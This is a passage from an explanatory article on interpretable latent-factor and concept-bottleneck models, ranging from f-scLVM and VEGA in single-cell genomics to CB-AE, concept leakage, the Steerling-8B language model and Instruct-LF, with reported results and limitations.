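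By default, f-scLVM has three unnamed factors that can affect almost every gene and are meant to absorb technical effects. The safeguard adds five that affect only a few genes. In 49,300 retinal cells, one of the broad factors accounted for most of the variation outside the named factors. It correlated with the number of genes detected in each cell, which depends partly on how well the measurement worked. Without an unnamed factor, some of this variation would probably have ended up in factors with biological names.

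VEGA can't add connections that are missing from its catalogue. It allows unnamed factors connected to every gene, but Seninge and colleagues recommend using at most 16, so that these don't capture information that the named factors should represent.

A large catalogue causes another problem for VEGA, because many gene sets overlap and the model's prior discourages correlated factors. If two sets would explain the data equally well, training may use one and ignore the other, and a biologist could wrongly conclude that the ignored process was inactive. To prevent this, Seninge and colleagues randomly switch factors off during training, which makes the model spread some of the same information across several factors. The reader then has to deal with overlapping factors, as in a large topic model.

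Seninge and colleagues also say that VEGA gives up some predictive performance for interpretability. Its decoder has a single linear layer, which limits how well the model can generate new data, such as the response of cells to a drug.

### Training some factors on labels

Photographs have no catalogue like Reactome, but people can label the concepts in them. A concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, is a predictive model trained on such labels. It first predicts the concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the answer, such as the species, from those concepts alone.

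Generating an image takes much more information than any list of labels contains. The concept bottleneck generative model (CBGM), which Ismail and colleagues published in 2024, therefore has one channel for the labelled concepts and an unnamed channel for everything else. Without the unnamed channel, the model would either produce poor images or encode the missing details in the concept units. But if the unnamed channel also contained the concepts, changing a concept unit might have no effect on the image, so a penalty pushes the two channels to represent different information. The semi-supervised digit model in Ross and colleagues' study had a similar division, with labelled buttons for the digit and unlabelled sliders for style.

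A CBGM needs labelled images and has to learn to generate images from scratch. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead start with an already trained generator. They split it in two and insert a small autoencoder, called CB-AE, between the parts, without changing the generator itself. The autoencoder's latent space contains the concepts and an unnamed channel of 40 numbers.

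CB-AE learns to do three things:

- It has to reconstruct the signal that passes between the two halves, so that the images stay the same.
- Its concept values have to match the labels that a separate image classifier gives to the generated images.
- When the program switches a concept, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling", the classifier has to see that change in the new image and no change in the other concepts.

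Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a simpler method, the concept controller (CC), which only learns to recognise the concepts in the generator's internal signal. To change a concept, the program searches for a small change to the signal that makes CC recognise the new value. The table shows how often a requested change succeeded. It also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, and the training time, in hours on one graphics processor, for two kinds of generator.

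| Method | Successful changes | FID (lower is better) | Training time, StyleGAN2 | Training time, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBGM | 25.6% | 9.10 | 50 | 240 |
| CB-AE | 47.3% | 9.52 | 14 | 29.5 |
| CC | 51.1% | 7.65 | 6 | 8.3 |

CC, which has no bottleneck, gives the best results, though almost half of the requested changes still failed. Its concepts aren't part of the process that generates an image, so they can't explain how the model produced it. Being able to control a concept is therefore weak evidence that a model is interpretable.

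The experiments used either 8 or 40 concepts for photographs of faces. CB-AE uses two numbers for each yes-or-no concept and 40 for the unnamed channel. That channel therefore makes up 40 of the 56 numbers in the bottleneck with 8 concepts, and 40 of 120 with 40 concepts. A longer list of concepts can thus reduce the unnamed share of the bottleneck, although this count doesn't measure how much information each number carries.

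### A unit can encode more than its concept

A labelled unit also needs checking because it can encode more than its concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the training objective requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding anything else. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole input and still meet that requirement.

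For example, a unit for "smiling" might have the value 2.0 for smiling men and 2.4 for smiling women. Both values indicate a smile, so the unit predicts its label perfectly, but a later part of the model can also use the difference to tell men from women. Changing the unit to remove a smile might then also change the person's apparent sex.

Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that makes the unit's value predictable from the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With their settings, the penalty for an image x is

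$$\tfrac12\,(\mu_j(x) - t_j)^2,$$

where $\mu_j(x)$ is the unit's average value for that image and $t_j$ is the target. This is the KL penalty of a VAE with a different centre. An ordinary VAE pulls every value towards 0, whereas here the label decides whether to pull it towards 3 or −3. At the ideal solution, every smiling face gives the same distribution of values, so the unit reveals nothing about the image beyond the label.

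The penalty also removes differences a reader might want to keep. A faint smile and a broad grin have the same label, so the unit should have the same value for both. A generative model would have to store the difference in its unnamed channel. Almudévar and colleagues designed their method for models that predict a label, where information outside the concepts may be lost.

Leakage may be worse when the list of concepts is short, because the list then leaves out more of the information the model needs. Adding concepts could reduce leakage, but someone would have more units to check.

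### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the two-channel design on a much larger scale. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Just before it chooses a token, it describes its internal state as a sum of three parts: $\hat{k}$ from 33,732 named concepts, $\hat{u}$ from 101,196 unnamed ones, and a remainder ε. Each concept has a strength and a direction, and $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ are weighted sums of these directions, much like Bz in factor analysis. If $W_y$ is the list of weights for a possible token y, the token's score is

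$$\hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

This lets researchers calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the choice of a token. Steerling-8B isn't strictly a latent-factor model, because its concepts have no prior distribution, but people interpret its concepts the same way they interpret latent factors.

To get the names, Madsen and colleagues had a language model write short tags for 44 million pieces of text. They grouped 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, and had the language model name the rest. The resulting 62,000 concepts included many near-copies. Checking every pair would have taken 1.9 billion comparisons, so they compared each concept only with its 20 nearest neighbours in meaning. After a few rounds of merging, 33,732 concepts remained.

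They then showed annotators the words most strongly associated with a concept and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted, without saying where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The ratings covered 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. The test also compared the names with words from the labelled text, so it doesn't show that Steerling-8B uses the concepts in the same way.

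Madsen and colleagues checked the model's own use of the concepts by looking at the tokens each concept's direction makes more likely. A language model rated how well these tokens matched the concept's name, with an average of 3.77 out of 5.

### What grows when this model grows

Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improves with scale. They trained models of different sizes and found that four properties improved with the amount of computing power used in training: how well the model recognises the labelled concepts, how separate the named and unnamed parts are, how much of the prediction goes through concepts of either kind, and how well the named directions match their names.

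However, every model in this comparison had the same list of concepts, so K stayed fixed as the network grew. The only test of a larger K was a small experiment that raised the number of unnamed concepts from three to five times the number of named ones (from 101,196 to 168,660). None of the measures improved noticeably. The main result is still relevant to the supposed trade-off between capacity and readability, because it shows that a model can gain capacity without adding factors.

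On the third measure, concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score in Steerling-8B. This includes unnamed concepts, so the figure doesn't show how much of the prediction a person could explain in words. In the last phase of training for the scaling experiments, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts could be active on each token, so most of the concepts listed for a reader could be unnamed. Madsen and colleagues could have raised the 88% to 100% by removing the contributions that don't come from concepts, but they kept them because the model performed considerably worse without them.

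Longer training also caused a problem that hadn't appeared in the small experiments. In the last third of the main training run, the named and unnamed parts began to encode overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two changes in the training schedule, which masked more of the input and made the model rely more on its own predictions of the concepts and less on the labels.

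They also tested whether adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state would make the model write about that concept. The table shows a language model's average ratings, from 0 to 2, for 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

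Adding a concept's direction produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues link these failures to less frequent concepts, and a larger catalogue is likely to contain more such concepts, so a name in the catalogue doesn't guarantee that the model has learned a working factor for it. They tested a version of the model from late in the main training run, and added practice with such interventions to a later stage of training.

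The design reduces performance moderately. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concepts' share of the parameters falls as the model grows, from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B. That fall also depends on keeping K fixed.

### Building factors from sentences

Another way to make factors readable is to put the data into words before looking for factors. Xie, Khot and colleagues (2025) do this with their Instruct-LF system in *Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions*. The user states a goal, such as finding out what kinds of films people like. A language model then reads each document separately and writes down properties relevant to the goal, such as an interest in Disney films.

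A smaller model then estimates how well each property fits each document, producing a table with documents as rows and properties as columns. A linear factor model groups the properties that tend to occur together. Each factor is therefore a list of short descriptions, so readers don't have to guess what a set of single words has in common. They also don't see properties unrelated to the goal.

Xie and colleagues tested the factors on conversations in which people recommended films to each other. For each test conversation, they found other conversations with similar factor values and suggested the films that were popular in them. The table shows how often the suggestions included the film that was actually recommended.

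| Method | First suggestion | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films overall | 4.3% | 9.1% | 21.2% |
| LDA | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| TopicGPT (language model only, best version) | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Instruct-LF with GPT-3.5 | 4.3% | 13.9% | 23.5% |

Instruct-LF did much better than the other methods of finding factors, but only slightly better than always suggesting popular films. Its lead over popular films was larger when it could make five suggestions, at about ten of the 211 test conversations. Across all the tasks that people judged, they chose Instruct-LF's factors 1.8 times as often as those of the best alternative.

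The language models in these experiments are now old. A current model might find good topics without the statistical step, so the gap between Instruct-LF and TopicGPT could be smaller today.

Instruct-LF makes each factor easier to read, but someone still has to summarise each group of descriptions, and a larger K means more groups. It can also miss patterns, because it can only group properties that the language model has written down. LDA can find words that occur together even if no reader has noticed that they do.
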